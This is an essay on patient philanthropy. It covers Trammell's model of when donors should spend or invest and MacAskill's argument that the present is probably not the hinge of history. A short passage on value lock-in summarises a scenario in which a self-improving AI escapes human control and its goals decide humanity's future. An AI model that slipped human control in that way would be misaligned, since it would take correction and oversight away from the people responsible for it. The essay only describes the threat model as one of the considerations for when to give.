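# Philip Trammell's case for delaying giving and the claim that the present is the hinge of history

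## Whether to give now or invest and give later

Patient philanthropy means investing money meant for good causes, possibly for generations, and spending it when it can do more good. The economist Philip Trammell has argued since 2019 that donors who care about the far future should usually do this. The strongest objection is that people alive today have an unusual chance to shape the whole future, so money held back now would miss its best use. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the "hinge of history", but William MacAskill, also a philosopher, has argued that it probably is not.

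A donor with $1,000 can give it to a charity today or put it in a fund that earns 5% a year after inflation. In 100 years her trustees would have about $131,500 to give away, and in 200 years about $17 million. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) open *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, with much the same calculation. They add that the trustees would know more than the donor did. Two hundred years ago, for example, nobody could have chosen to fund anti-malarial bed nets, because neither the nets nor the germ theory of disease existed.

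The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the risks that somebody seizes the fund, that the trustees drift from the donor's aims, and that doing good gets more expensive as the world gets richer. The fund's growth is also much smaller relative to the rest of the economy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, puts the absolute growth over 200 years at 17,000 times. But if the return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of that economy grows only sevenfold. Absolute growth matters more to a donor who wants to buy things for people, while relative growth matters more to one who wants to win political contests against other rich players.

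Still, if the fund survives intact and each dollar does as much good as the one before it, giving today beats waiting a century only if a dollar does more than 131 times as much good now as it would then. On those assumptions, showing that the present is an important time would not be enough to justify giving now.

At the time of the interview, Trammell was a graduate student in economics at Oxford and a researcher at the university's Global Priorities Institute. He is now a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI and its economics, and a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. MacAskill taught moral philosophy at Oxford and co-founded the Global Priorities Institute, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, which studies how to navigate an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research.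 Both men come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They address much of their argument to the movement's longtermists, who hold that an action's effects on the very distant future matter most.

### Parfit's claim and two pictures behind it

Parfit made the claim at least three times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He explained that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the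 galaxy.

He made his strongest claim about the present in a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015. By then he thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could found a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and the present might be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it".

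Parfit offered very little argument for the sweeping claim that the present is the hinge of history. MacAskill found only one argument, in the talk and not in the books, that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end a species confined to one planet, so the danger is greatest before people settle others. MacAskill therefore looked for views that would imply the claim, and found two.

He calls one the Time of Perils, a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that on many planets a species might discover science, quickly acquire the means to destroy itself, and then either learn restraint or perish. On this view, humanity entered its dangerous period with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will soon add to the danger. The period ends within a few centuries, when people become wise enough to manage their technology or spread so widely that no single disaster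 can kill them all. The philosopher Toby Ord, who defends a version of this view in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six.

High risk alone would not make the present a hinge. If the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century may matter more. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and the reason for caring so much about extinction disappears. People now must also be able to reduce the risk. MacAskill remarks that a high risk nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but would not matter to donors' decisions. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that longtermists might be well placed to reduce the risk because so few others are trying.

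The other picture is value lock-in, in which some technology lets the people or machines in charge at the time make their values govern the rest of civilisation's future. MacAskill associates the best-known version with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI. In their scenario, developers build an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. If humans fail to control it, its goals determine what happens to every resource within reach. Otherwise, that depends on the preferences of whoever controls it, which MacAskill notes in his forum post could be everyone or a small group.

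The post credits Carl Shulman, another researcher on the long-term future, with a more general version of the idea. In his version, the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

The lock-in and time-of-perils views overlap in practice, since almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from AI that escapes human control. But they have different implications for when donors should give. On the lock-in view, nearly everything important happens within a few decades or a century, starting about now. A time of perils could last for several centuries, long enough for a fund to grow a great deal before the danger has passed.

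### What influentialness measures

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He uses this term because "important" and "critical" are too vague for deciding when to spend. Trammell calls the same quantity "hingeyness", a word MacAskill thought too unserious. Under the test in the forum post, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living at that time than to one living at the other, on condition that the recipient spends it on direct work and does not invest it.

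The condition that only direct spending counts matters because without it earlier people would nearly always rank as more influential. Anyone who can invest at a positive return can pass a larger sum to a more influential generation and share the credit for what it does. So when MacAskill describes past generations as less influential than the present one, he means only that their direct spending could do less. A donor in 1600 with a reliable way to pass money down to the present might still have done an enormous amount of good by saving.

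Influence also depends on knowledge. If a hunter-gatherer once had the chance to set the course of the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, since nobody then could have used resources to do more expected good by acting on it. Later people may therefore be more influential than people today, even with worse opportunities, if their better understanding of the world and morality makes up the difference.

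MacAskill illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing well, a future person would have an 80% chance, and a good choice is worth 1 unit and a bad one nothing. The donor should pass the money on, and should accept a loss of up to 0.2 units to do so. The same reasoning covers opportunities that nobody has thought of yet. If the donor's best option today is worth 1, and a successor has an even chance of finding one worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the successor's options average 1.25 and the donor should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65 and the donor should spend now. He admits that this treats future people "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines for turning resources into good outcomes.

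Under this definition, influence depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they never tried. People in an eventful century are also not necessarily more influential. More may have happened in the 20th century than in the 17th, but about five times as many people were alive to shape it, so a single altruist might have had more effect in the 17th. Influence also varies among people alive at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic may have no way to act on the opportunities that make the present special, so strictly speaking, MacAskill would rather compare particular people at particular times than whole eras.

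In this debate, MacAskill uses "investing" to mean both saving money and spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists who will be around to act later. In the forum post, he calls saving and movement-building "buck-passing" strategies because both hand resources to later decision-makers. Someone who spends a career recruiting people to a cause is therefore investing, even if this year's donations pay their salary.

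MacAskill's hinge of history claim is that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomically large number. "Among the very most" could mean, say, among the top million. This is bolder than Parfit's claim, which was about the next few centuries. MacAskill asks about people living now because that is what a donor needs to know. If the most influential time is a century away, the donor has a reason to save for it.

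Trammell made the same point to Wiblin and colleagues. Even if he believed that humanity's influence would stay high for the next 400 years, he would still invest, because a fund started today would have far more to spend in year 350. A patient donor could therefore agree with Parfit about the coming centuries and still keep saving. A much shorter period of high influence, covering this year or the next ten, would justify spending heavily now.

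### Who stands where

MacAskill argues that the claim that the present is the hinge of history is "quite unlikely to be true", and he uses that conclusion to support investing. Many readers will expect him to answer the question in his title with a yes, because he is well known for urging people to take the long-run future seriously. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the chapter also concludes that "the case for investment remains strong". MacAskill agreed with Trammell on the general question of timing, took the framework for his definition from Trammell's model of when to give, and thanks Trammell in both the post and the chapter.

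Their opponents think the present is pivotal, and in 2019 they included much of MacAskill's own circle. He wrote in the forum post that many longtermists he knew would put the chance that this is the most influential century ever above 30%. Ord and Shulman replied in the comments, arguing that earlier centuries deserve a much higher starting probability than he had given them. Parfit is hard to count as an opponent, since he was making a claim about history and, in the passages MacAskill quotes, never advised anyone on when to give.

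MacAskill and Trammell both qualified their positions. MacAskill acknowledged in the post that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge might justify putting significant resources into the work that would be best if we did. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that spending could be justified even if this were not the most important century ever. Because a fund faces some risk of theft or drift in every period, it would be enough for this century to be the most important of the next ten or so, though he was not convinced that it was.

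In the early 2010s, effective altruists debated whether to give now or later, but they mostly considered global poverty and a span of about ten years. The economist Robin Hanson, an exception, wrote about saving for centuries. Trammell took up the longer span in *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in June 2019. The abstract describes the hinge as "a time with high-impact opportunities which will soon vanish", and lists it with investment returns and changes in a donor's values as things to weigh. MacAskill's forum post followed in September.

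Trammell set out a formal model in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) and concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. The 80,000 Hours interview came out in March 2020. By September, MacAskill had reworked his post into a paper, which appeared in 2022 as a chapter of *Ethics and Existence*, a volume on Parfit's legacy.

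MacAskill returned to the timing of giving in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode with his colleague Tom Davidson dated 30 July 2026. They discuss early-stage research, including the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. They think this case is much weaker for small donors. The advice to large donors is still to wait, but only until the intelligence explosion, which the lock-in story had treated as the hinge itself.

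## Trammell's case for waiting

In Trammell's model, a donor decides what share of a fund to spend each year and invests the rest. The best share depends on the return she earns, the risk of losing the money, how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks, and whether influentialness is rising or falling.

### The best share to spend each year

The good that a donor does in a year depends on how much she spends and on how influential the year is, written h. Doubling h doubles the good that a given sum does. Doubling her spending usually does less than double the good, because she funds the best projects first. The parameter η measures how quickly these returns diminish. When she doubles her spending, the value of the next dollar halves if η is 1 and falls to a quarter if η is 2. Spending x does h·x^(1−η)/(1−η) units of good, or h·ln(x) when η is exactly 1.

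A patient donor has no pure time preference, meaning she does not value a benefit less just because it comes later. She still discounts later spending at a loss rate, δ, because somebody may seize the fund, its trustees may drift from its purpose, or humanity may die out before the money is spent.

Suppose the fund earns a return of r a year and influentialness grows at a rate of g. If she holds a dollar back for a year, it grows by r, she runs a risk δ of losing it, and the good it can do rises by g. Diminishing returns aside, she gains r − δ + g by waiting. She should therefore plan to spend more later than now, up to the point where the later dollars do so much less good that moving another one forward gains her nothing. That happens when her spending grows by (r − δ + g)/η a year. The fund has to grow at the same rate to keep up, so she can take out only what is left of the return:

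**share to spend each year = r − (r − δ + g)/η**

The economist Frank Ramsey published the underlying result in 1928. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Trammell with this way of writing it. The post's version has no term for influentialness, which is equivalent to setting g to zero. With g at zero, a return of 5% and a loss rate of 0.5%, a $1 million fund that survives would pay out as follows.

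| Rule | Share spent each year | First year | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, η = 1 | 0.5% | $5,000 | about $408,000 |
| Formula, η = 2 | 2.75% | $27,500 | about $254,000 |
| US minimum for foundations | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

When η is 1, the best share equals the loss rate, whatever the return. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets the donor reach the same future sum by saving less, and at η = 1 the two effects cancel. Trammell offered this to Wiblin and colleagues as a rule of thumb for patient donors as a group, at a time of typical influence. He warned that the "fund" must include the present value of what these donors expect to give later from income.

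US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. A foundation that earns 5% and pays out 5% never grows. Whatever the value of η, the formula gives that payout rate only if the loss rate is also 5%, or if influentialness is falling fast. With a loss rate of 0.5%, influentialness would have to fall by 4.5% a year, halving about every 15 years. Many large foundations seem to aim for the minimum or less. According to Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026), the research firm FoundationMark found that 17 of the 40 largest had average payouts under 5% over five years.

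Trammell estimated in 2020 that effective altruists were also spending about 5% of their assets a year. He thought this rate was a little too high. If it was right, he thought, that was only by accident, because their largest funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted to spend faster but had not yet hired enough staff. He also put the chance that he would decide within five years that he should have recommended less saving at about one in three.

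The formula fails when η is low. With the same return and loss rate, it gives a negative share for any η below 0.9, and minus 4% at η = 0.5. The good done by each extra dollar then falls so slowly as spending grows that waiting another year is always better than spending now, so the donor never spends anything and never does any good. Small donors are close to this position, because a few thousand dollars hardly changes what the next dollar can do for a big cause.

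Trammell answered this worry in a comment under *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current...*, a forum thread about the interview. A fund that keeps growing will eventually supply much of the money for its cause, and its spending will then lower the value of each additional dollar. Once another year's growth only just makes up for the risk of losing the fund, the trustees should start spending.

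Trammell guessed that a patient donor should start spending after about 50 years if one other donor funds the same narrow cause, starts with a fund of the same size and is about as impatient as most people. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until she owned a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take 1,000 years. He admitted that she would probably never get that far, but thought that waiting was still the best policy in expectation. If a fund has a 0.5% chance of being lost each year, it has a 78% chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000. Waiting is therefore feasible for the narrow cause, but for the broad one nearly all the expected good comes from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

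### Other people's impatience

Trammell argues that waiting is a good deal for donors, even though waiting alone won't let them beat the market, because most people are impatient and investment returns compensate them for waiting.

Suppose anyone can turn $1 into $1.06 by next year, and that doing a given amount of good will cost 4% more by then because people will be richer. If people are indifferent between $1 now and $1.06 next year, they must discount their own future welfare by about 2% a year. People also tend to care less about their descendants than about themselves, which pushes returns up further. A donor who doesn't discount welfare for either reason gains about 2% for every year she waits, minus the loss rate. The gain doesn't depend on economic growth, because the gap lasts as long as people are impatient. But if the loss rate is above 2%, she should give now. Part of any real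 return also pays investors for taking risks, as Trammell acknowledged, so impatience doesn't explain the whole gap.

Land prices show the effect more directly. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as the freehold, so someone who buys the freehold and sells the lease gets the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the freehold price. Relative to the price of land, that stake grows tenfold in a century, or about 2.3% a year. If the same ratio held for another century, the land from year 200 onwards would cost about 1% of the freehold price.

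The same gap lets a patient fund grow richer relative to everyone else. A return two percentage points above economic growth multiplies the fund's share of the economy 52-fold in 200 years, compared with sevenfold for a return one point above. This can't go on forever, because patient owners would end up with most of the world's assets and returns would fall. Trammell therefore suggested that now may be an unusually good time to save. Wiblin objected that interest rates have been high for as long as people have been lending. Trammell replied that property rights have only recently been secure enough for a fund to last.

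The case for waiting is harder to make when the recipients are the world's poorest people, since their incomes may grow faster than the fund. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, another forum post, assumes that a gift's benefit depends on its size relative to what the recipients already consume. Under that assumption, a small gift does more good later if the fund's return exceeds the growth rate of their consumption. Some poor countries are catching up with rich ones quickly enough for consumption to outgrow the fund for years or decades.

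Trammell accepted this and calculated how long a donor would need to wait even if poverty disappeared entirely. With a return of 4.4% and growth of 2%, after 279 years her fund would be 165,000 times larger and an ordinary investor in a rich country would be 250 times richer. On his assumptions, giving the fund to such investors then would do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the poorest people today. He meant this as a limit on the catch-up argument, not as a recommendation. The result holds only if more money still makes very rich people at least slightly better off and a gain to them counts as much as an equal gain to the poor.

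Impatience also matters when several donors fund the same cause. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) drops economists' usual assumption that all the donors discount the future at the same rate, and finds that they behave very differently as a result. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing in the early years and impatient ones spend nothing later. If two foundations fund research on the same disease, for example, the impatient one spends heavily at first, so extra money from the patient one would add little in those years. The patient foundation does better to wait until the other's money has run out. The impatient foundation can take advantage of this by spending even faster and leaving the patient one to pay for the later years, which Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage".

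Trammell compared what a patient funder achieves by following its own schedule with what it achieves when forced to act less patiently, for example by a payout rule. The ratio of the first to the second typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the starting money shrinks towards zero. Small patient donors in a field full of impatient ones therefore have the most to gain by waiting, in proportion to their means. In his 2020 paper, Trammell found that such a donor often does best to invest everything until she can afford to subsidise patience in others, for example by promising to match whatever they spend on the cause in 20 years' time.

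A bigger funder may offset a donor's choice of when to give. Trammell thought it quite likely that for every dollar his listeners saved, Open Philanthropy would spend about a dollar more, in which case their timing would hardly matter.

### Whether a fund can last

Trammell's figure of 0.5% a year for drift and seizure comes from what he called a "cursory look" at institutions of the past thousand years. He judged that those that were meant to last and had fairly well-defined values typically kept to their purpose for about 200 years. For example, some medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty had palaces two centuries later. He left out family trusts, which have mostly done badly, because he thought a charitable fund would not resemble one.

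That is weak evidence for a number that determines the answer when η is 1. It is also hard to say what counts as drift. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, has kept to its mission for about 400 years, but nobody knows whether its founders cared about Scots in particular or just wanted to address a pressing problem of their day.

Other risks push the rate up. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* cites an estimate that nations have a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist in any year. That would match Trammell's whole figure without counting misconduct by trustees, although a fund can reduce this risk by spreading its assets across countries. A commenter on the post objected that it ignored partial seizures, even though two chances of losing half the money are roughly as bad as one chance of losing all of it. Trammell's 0.5% also leaves out existential catastrophe, which would add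 almost 0.2% a year if Ord's estimate of a one in six chance this century is right. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* suggests starting from the discount rate that market returns imply for ordinary investors and adjusting it for how philanthropists differ, which avoids guessing at each risk separately.

Benjamin Franklin tried something close to Trammell's plan. He left £2,000 to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen, and the money grew to millions of dollars. It could have grown far more. At 5% a year after inflation, £2,000 becomes about £35 million in 200 years, in the pounds of Franklin's day. As Trammell remembered it, Philadelphia spent its money after about a century and Boston put its share into low-return municipal bonds. Trammell thought Franklin might still have done more good this way than by spending the money at once. A man named Holdeen made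 a more ambitious attempt, with a trust meant to pay his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and a judge let them have the money.

The waqfs, charitable endowments under Islamic law, are the best evidence both for and against waiting. Founders set them up to serve a fixed purpose forever, such as funding education across the Ottoman Empire or running a single soup kitchen in Palestine. By Trammell's recollection, they came to own between a tenth and a third of the economy in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, and most carried out their missions well enough. Then states seized them, or they collapsed along with the old political order in the First World War. One conquest or reform can end every endowment in a region at once, so thousands of failures may reflect only a few independent misfortunes. But the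 waqfs also suggest that growing rich makes a fund a target for seizure, and Trammell's plan depends on the fund growing rich.

If δ rises with the size of the fund, the calculations above are too optimistic for the funds that succeed. Trammell was not sure that it does. A rich fund can pay for lawyers and lobbyists, and patient donors could keep many small funds instead of one large one. Splitting the money would probably protect it less against legislation than against theft. Trammell had suggested British charitable trusts as a way around the American payout rule, but Britain has already considered a 5% payout rule for such trusts.

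He also argued that uncertainty about the loss rate is a reason to wait. Suppose η is 1 and the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. A fund lasts 1,000 years on average at the lower rate and 111 at the higher one, so its expected life is about 556 years. If the rate were known to be 0.5%, the average of the two, its expected life would be 200 years. The uncertainty lowers the best share to spend in the first year from 0.5% to 0.18%.

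Uncertainty about returns can work the same way. An even chance of earning 10% a year or nothing for a century gives an average of about 6,900 times the original sum, against 131 times for a certain 5%. Lempel pointed out that the fund would be enormous if it earned the high return, so each dollar would do less good. His objection is strong here, since at η = 1 the best share doesn't depend on the return. It is weaker against the argument about the loss rate, though that argument makes the case for waiting depend even more on the chance that funds are much safer than they look.

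### Recruiting people instead of buying shares

A young movement can grow much faster than the stock market, so a patient donor might do better to spend her money recruiting other donors. Like MacAskill, Trammell counted such recruiting as investment, but only under conditions that much of it probably doesn't meet.

The recruits must be willing to invest or recruit others themselves. If they give everything to charity the following year, the compounding stops. The donor must also subtract what the recruits would have done anyway. Buying shares helps to create new factories and other capital, whereas recruiting mostly redirects existing money and effort. The easiest people to recruit are often those who were already doing something similar. Trammell preferred long conversations with a few rich donors to mass publicity, because the full argument for patience is hard to explain in 30 seconds.

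Wiblin worried that a movement devoted to recruiting recruiters would look like a Ponzi scheme, and that people would rightly distrust it. Trammell replied that growth would eventually slow or stop being worthwhile, and the movement would then start spending. He accepted that some direct work before then would help people learn and show good faith.

Research can also count as investment if it makes everything the movement does later more effective, but it has to beat the return on shares. Trammell admitted that he hadn't calculated whether his own work did.

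So a patient donor may have good reason to spend nearly all her cash now. The forum post *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on...* tentatively recommends that longtermists spend rather than save at current margins, whether they focus on opportunities in the distant future or on urgent ones.

### Could the poor invest the money themselves?

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a philanthropist gave them $10 billion through GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers, and the recipients put it in an index fund earning 7%, they and their heirs would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. If she instead kept the money in the same fund and handed it over in 2126, the recipients would get the same sum but would have had no control over it for a century. If poor people would rather spend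 the money on food and medicine than invest it, presumably they need those things more.

This works well against a donor who claims to be waiting for the sake of people alive today. Trammell replied in the comments that his argument was also about their descendants. People discount their own futures and their descendants' welfare, so he thinks donors should do what is best for all of them, "which is to be more patient than they prefer". Another commenter, groundsloth, added that most of the people a patient donor hopes to help do not exist yet. Their ancestors would consume part of any gift made now, and nobody knows whose descendants will be poorest in 100 years. The disagreement is partly moral, since Bouchard puts great weight on recipients' freedom to decide for themselves and Trammell wants to correct for a bias in those decisions.

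The case for waiting also depends partly on what poor people can earn on the money they receive. A commenter, David T, cited trials of cash transfers in which replacing a thatched roof with a tin one returned at least 19% a year, far more than shares. In groundsloth's view such gains fade, because children inherit only part of a parent's rise in income. Trammell had made a similar point to Wiblin and colleagues. He argued that to beat the fund, a gift's benefits would have to keep compounding faster than the market for as long as the fund lasts. If that were common, a school built centuries ago would by now dominate its region's economy. Trammell's argument doesn't count the benefits to everyone helped in the meantime, which David T thought a fair comparison should include.

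Bouchard's second argument is about the cost of saving a life now and in 100 years. At $5,500 a life, the upper end of the charity evaluator GiveWell's range, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people now. If the poorest countries are as rich in 2126 as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. But this result depends on stopping at 100 years. If the fund keeps earning 7% and the cost of saving a life rises by 2% a year after 2126, it takes about 110 years for waiting to save more lives than giving now, or a little over 120 with a loss rate of 0.5%. At a return of 5%, it takes about 180 years even if the fund faces no risk. Trammell said giving now could be better than waiting 100 years without contradicting his argument, which implies only that some later date is probably better still.

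Some causes have no recipients who could invest. Jason, another commenter, imagined a donor in 1900 who wanted to advance gay rights. Her money would have achieved little then, and she might have done better to save it until public opinion began to change. Bouchard called this free-riding, since opinion changes partly because earlier campaigners paid to change it. Jason answered that money could not have removed some of the obstacles in 1900, such as the influence of religion and the views of an older generation.

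## MacAskill's case that the present is not the hinge, and the replies

The calculations so far mostly treat every year as equally influential. MacAskill argues that donors have no good reason to think the present is special enough to overturn those calculations. The hinge of history claim, which he labels HH, ranks people alive today among an astronomically large number of people, so it includes a prediction that humanity has a very long future.

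He also considers a weaker claim, Restricted-HH, which compares people alive today only with the billions or hundreds of billions who will live in the next 1,000 years. Gregory Lewis, commenting on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, had pointed out that donors need to compare the present only with times they can pass money on to.

### The base-rate argument

MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this assumption, before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. A Scot's chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland would then be 100 in 5.4 million. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years with only a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. Even with only a hundred trillion people, your chance of being among the million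 most influential would be 1 in 100 million.

Evidence can raise that figure, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds you started with by this factor gives your new odds. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the factor as the new odds themselves, but that is a slip and doesn't affect his calculation.)

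Getting from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. On reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of about 3. A factor of 100 conventionally counts as decisive. The evidence for HH consists of informal arguments about future events, and few outside critics have examined those arguments. MacAskill can't see how this evidence could be three million times as strong as the evidence from a well-run trial.

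In the forum post he also tried to estimate the Bayes factor directly. People at other times might have seen signs that they were living at the hinge, since early Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars could all have looked decisive at the time. If people at the real hinge would certainly see such signs, and people in only one of the past hundred centuries saw them mistakenly, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the Bayes factor is at most 100. A factor of 100 raises the post's starting probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. After allowing for the ways in which the present really is unusual, he settled on between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable".

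A claim can have a very low starting probability and still deserve belief. If you shuffle a deck of cards and deal it out, the order you see had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but you should still believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, from two to ace in each suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because an unshuffled deck would explain the result far better. MacAskill calls claims like that of a perfectly ordered shuffle "fishy", and thinks HH is one of them. He suspects that HH seems true because people reason badly about the importance of their own time.

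Current events are vivid and future ones are unknown, so the present is likely to look more important than it is. More than 2,000 years ago, Li Si told the ruler of Qin that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, as MacAskill does, also have a motive to overstate the danger.

One commenter pointed out that people have also made the opposite mistake of failing to recognize a hinge. Lucretius and Newton both noticed the rapid innovation around them and explained it away as a young or recently devastated world catching up. MacAskill replied that missed hinges don't reduce the number of false alarms. He added that if every generation really is more influential than the last, that is a reason to save.

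### Ord's objection to the starting probability

Ord agreed that no available evidence could overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, so he disputed the prior. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can't happen in a later century if it has already happened, so the chance that it happens in a given century should fall as you look further ahead.

Ord used Laplace's rule of succession to put a number on this. Under the rule, something that hasn't happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Homo sapiens has been around for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord preferred to count lifetimes, because populations used to be much smaller. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. The next century then counts as about a twentieth of human history, and the chance rises to about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant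 he liked better. Ordinary evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

MacAskill objected that the rule's answer depends on whether you start counting at the first mammals, the first cities or the first computers. Applied to strength, he argued, the rule would make the first person who ever lived 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. And in a world of three people, the chances it gives them of being the most influential would add up to only three-quarters, although one of them must be.

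Ord replied that he would use the rule only where one occurrence rules out later ones, or where the future population is radically uncertain. He also accepted that, when time is counted in centuries, the rule gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of having got this far without a decisive event. But he thought MacAskill's prior had a worse problem, because it assigns almost no probability to extinction or lock-in next century before anyone has looked at the evidence.

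Ord and MacAskill were partly talking about different things. Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill was estimating the chance that people today can do more good with a unit of resources than anyone else. MacAskill distinguished these two senses of "influential" when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*.

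By the end of the exchange, MacAskill and Ord agreed that earlier times deserve more weight, but not how much more. Ord acknowledged that neither side could therefore win by appealing to priors alone. Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns and put the chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries at about 2%. In his chapter, MacAskill dismisses Ord's proposal as a "red herring" and treats the advantages of being early as evidence rather than as part of the prior. Donors still have to decide how large those advantages are.

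### Short futures

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that HH isn't the claim Parfit made. For Parfit, the present is the hinge because humanity might not survive it. HH assumes a vast future population, so anyone who knew HH was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. MacAskill's argument then fails, because the right prior is the average of 1/N over all possible population sizes N, not 1 divided by the average N, and short futures contribute far more to the average of 1/N than long ones do. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the chance that a given one of them is among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times the figure MacAskill gets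 for a civilisation spread across the galaxy. The chance that this century is the most influential from now on is at least 10%, because if it is the last, there are no later centuries that could be more influential.

William Kiely had made the same point in a 2019 comment on the forum post. He calculated that if the risk of extinction is 1% per century for up to 1,000 centuries, the chance that this century is the most influential of those remaining is about 4.65%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a forum version of Mogensen's reply, got a figure just under 1% when he also included past people.

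MacAskill admitted to Kiely that he had averaged wrongly, but argued that the extra probability comes from worlds with short futures, in which being the most influential person matters much less. Kiely answered that the length of the future may depend on what people do now. People who could have prevented extinction but failed to do so had enormous influence, even though their world's future was short.

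Kiely is right about that, so HH leaves out some of the cases donors should care about most. MacAskill still has a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity will probably survive. Someone who accepts Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century and is sure the present is the hinge must also think HH is probably true, including its claim that the future will be long.

### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that influentialness has risen over time, mainly because people have gained knowledge and opportunities. Both should keep growing, so future people will probably be more influential still.

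MacAskill would rather an educated European in 1600 had saved their money for people today. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium. Most people of the time accepted slavery and torture, and nobody knew how long humanity might last. MacAskill finds the case less clear for someone in 1920 or 1970, but would still rather they had saved. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Philosophers still have no good theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous value, and nobody knows how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, which is hard to reconcile with the view that now is the best time to act on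 it.

Trammell made much the same argument to Wiblin and colleagues, but they weren't sure it held for the recent past. Lempel suggested that a donor in the 1950s, 60s or 70s might well have made quite good use of the money by working to prevent nuclear war or eradicate smallpox. Trammell agreed that the matter was ambiguous but suspected hindsight bias, because it is easy to tell now who was working on the right things and a donor at the time couldn't. MacAskill similarly says of smallpox that nobody could have known in advance how well global health work would go.

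Shulman went further and thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work directly on long-term risks. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had already discussed advanced AI, and people had worried about engineered plagues since early in the century. So few people worked on these risks that an altruist could have founded a whole field, which does far more good per person than making an existing field 1% bigger. Influence, in MacAskill's sense, depends on what an extra unit of resources can do, so it can fall as more altruists arrive, even while knowledge grows.

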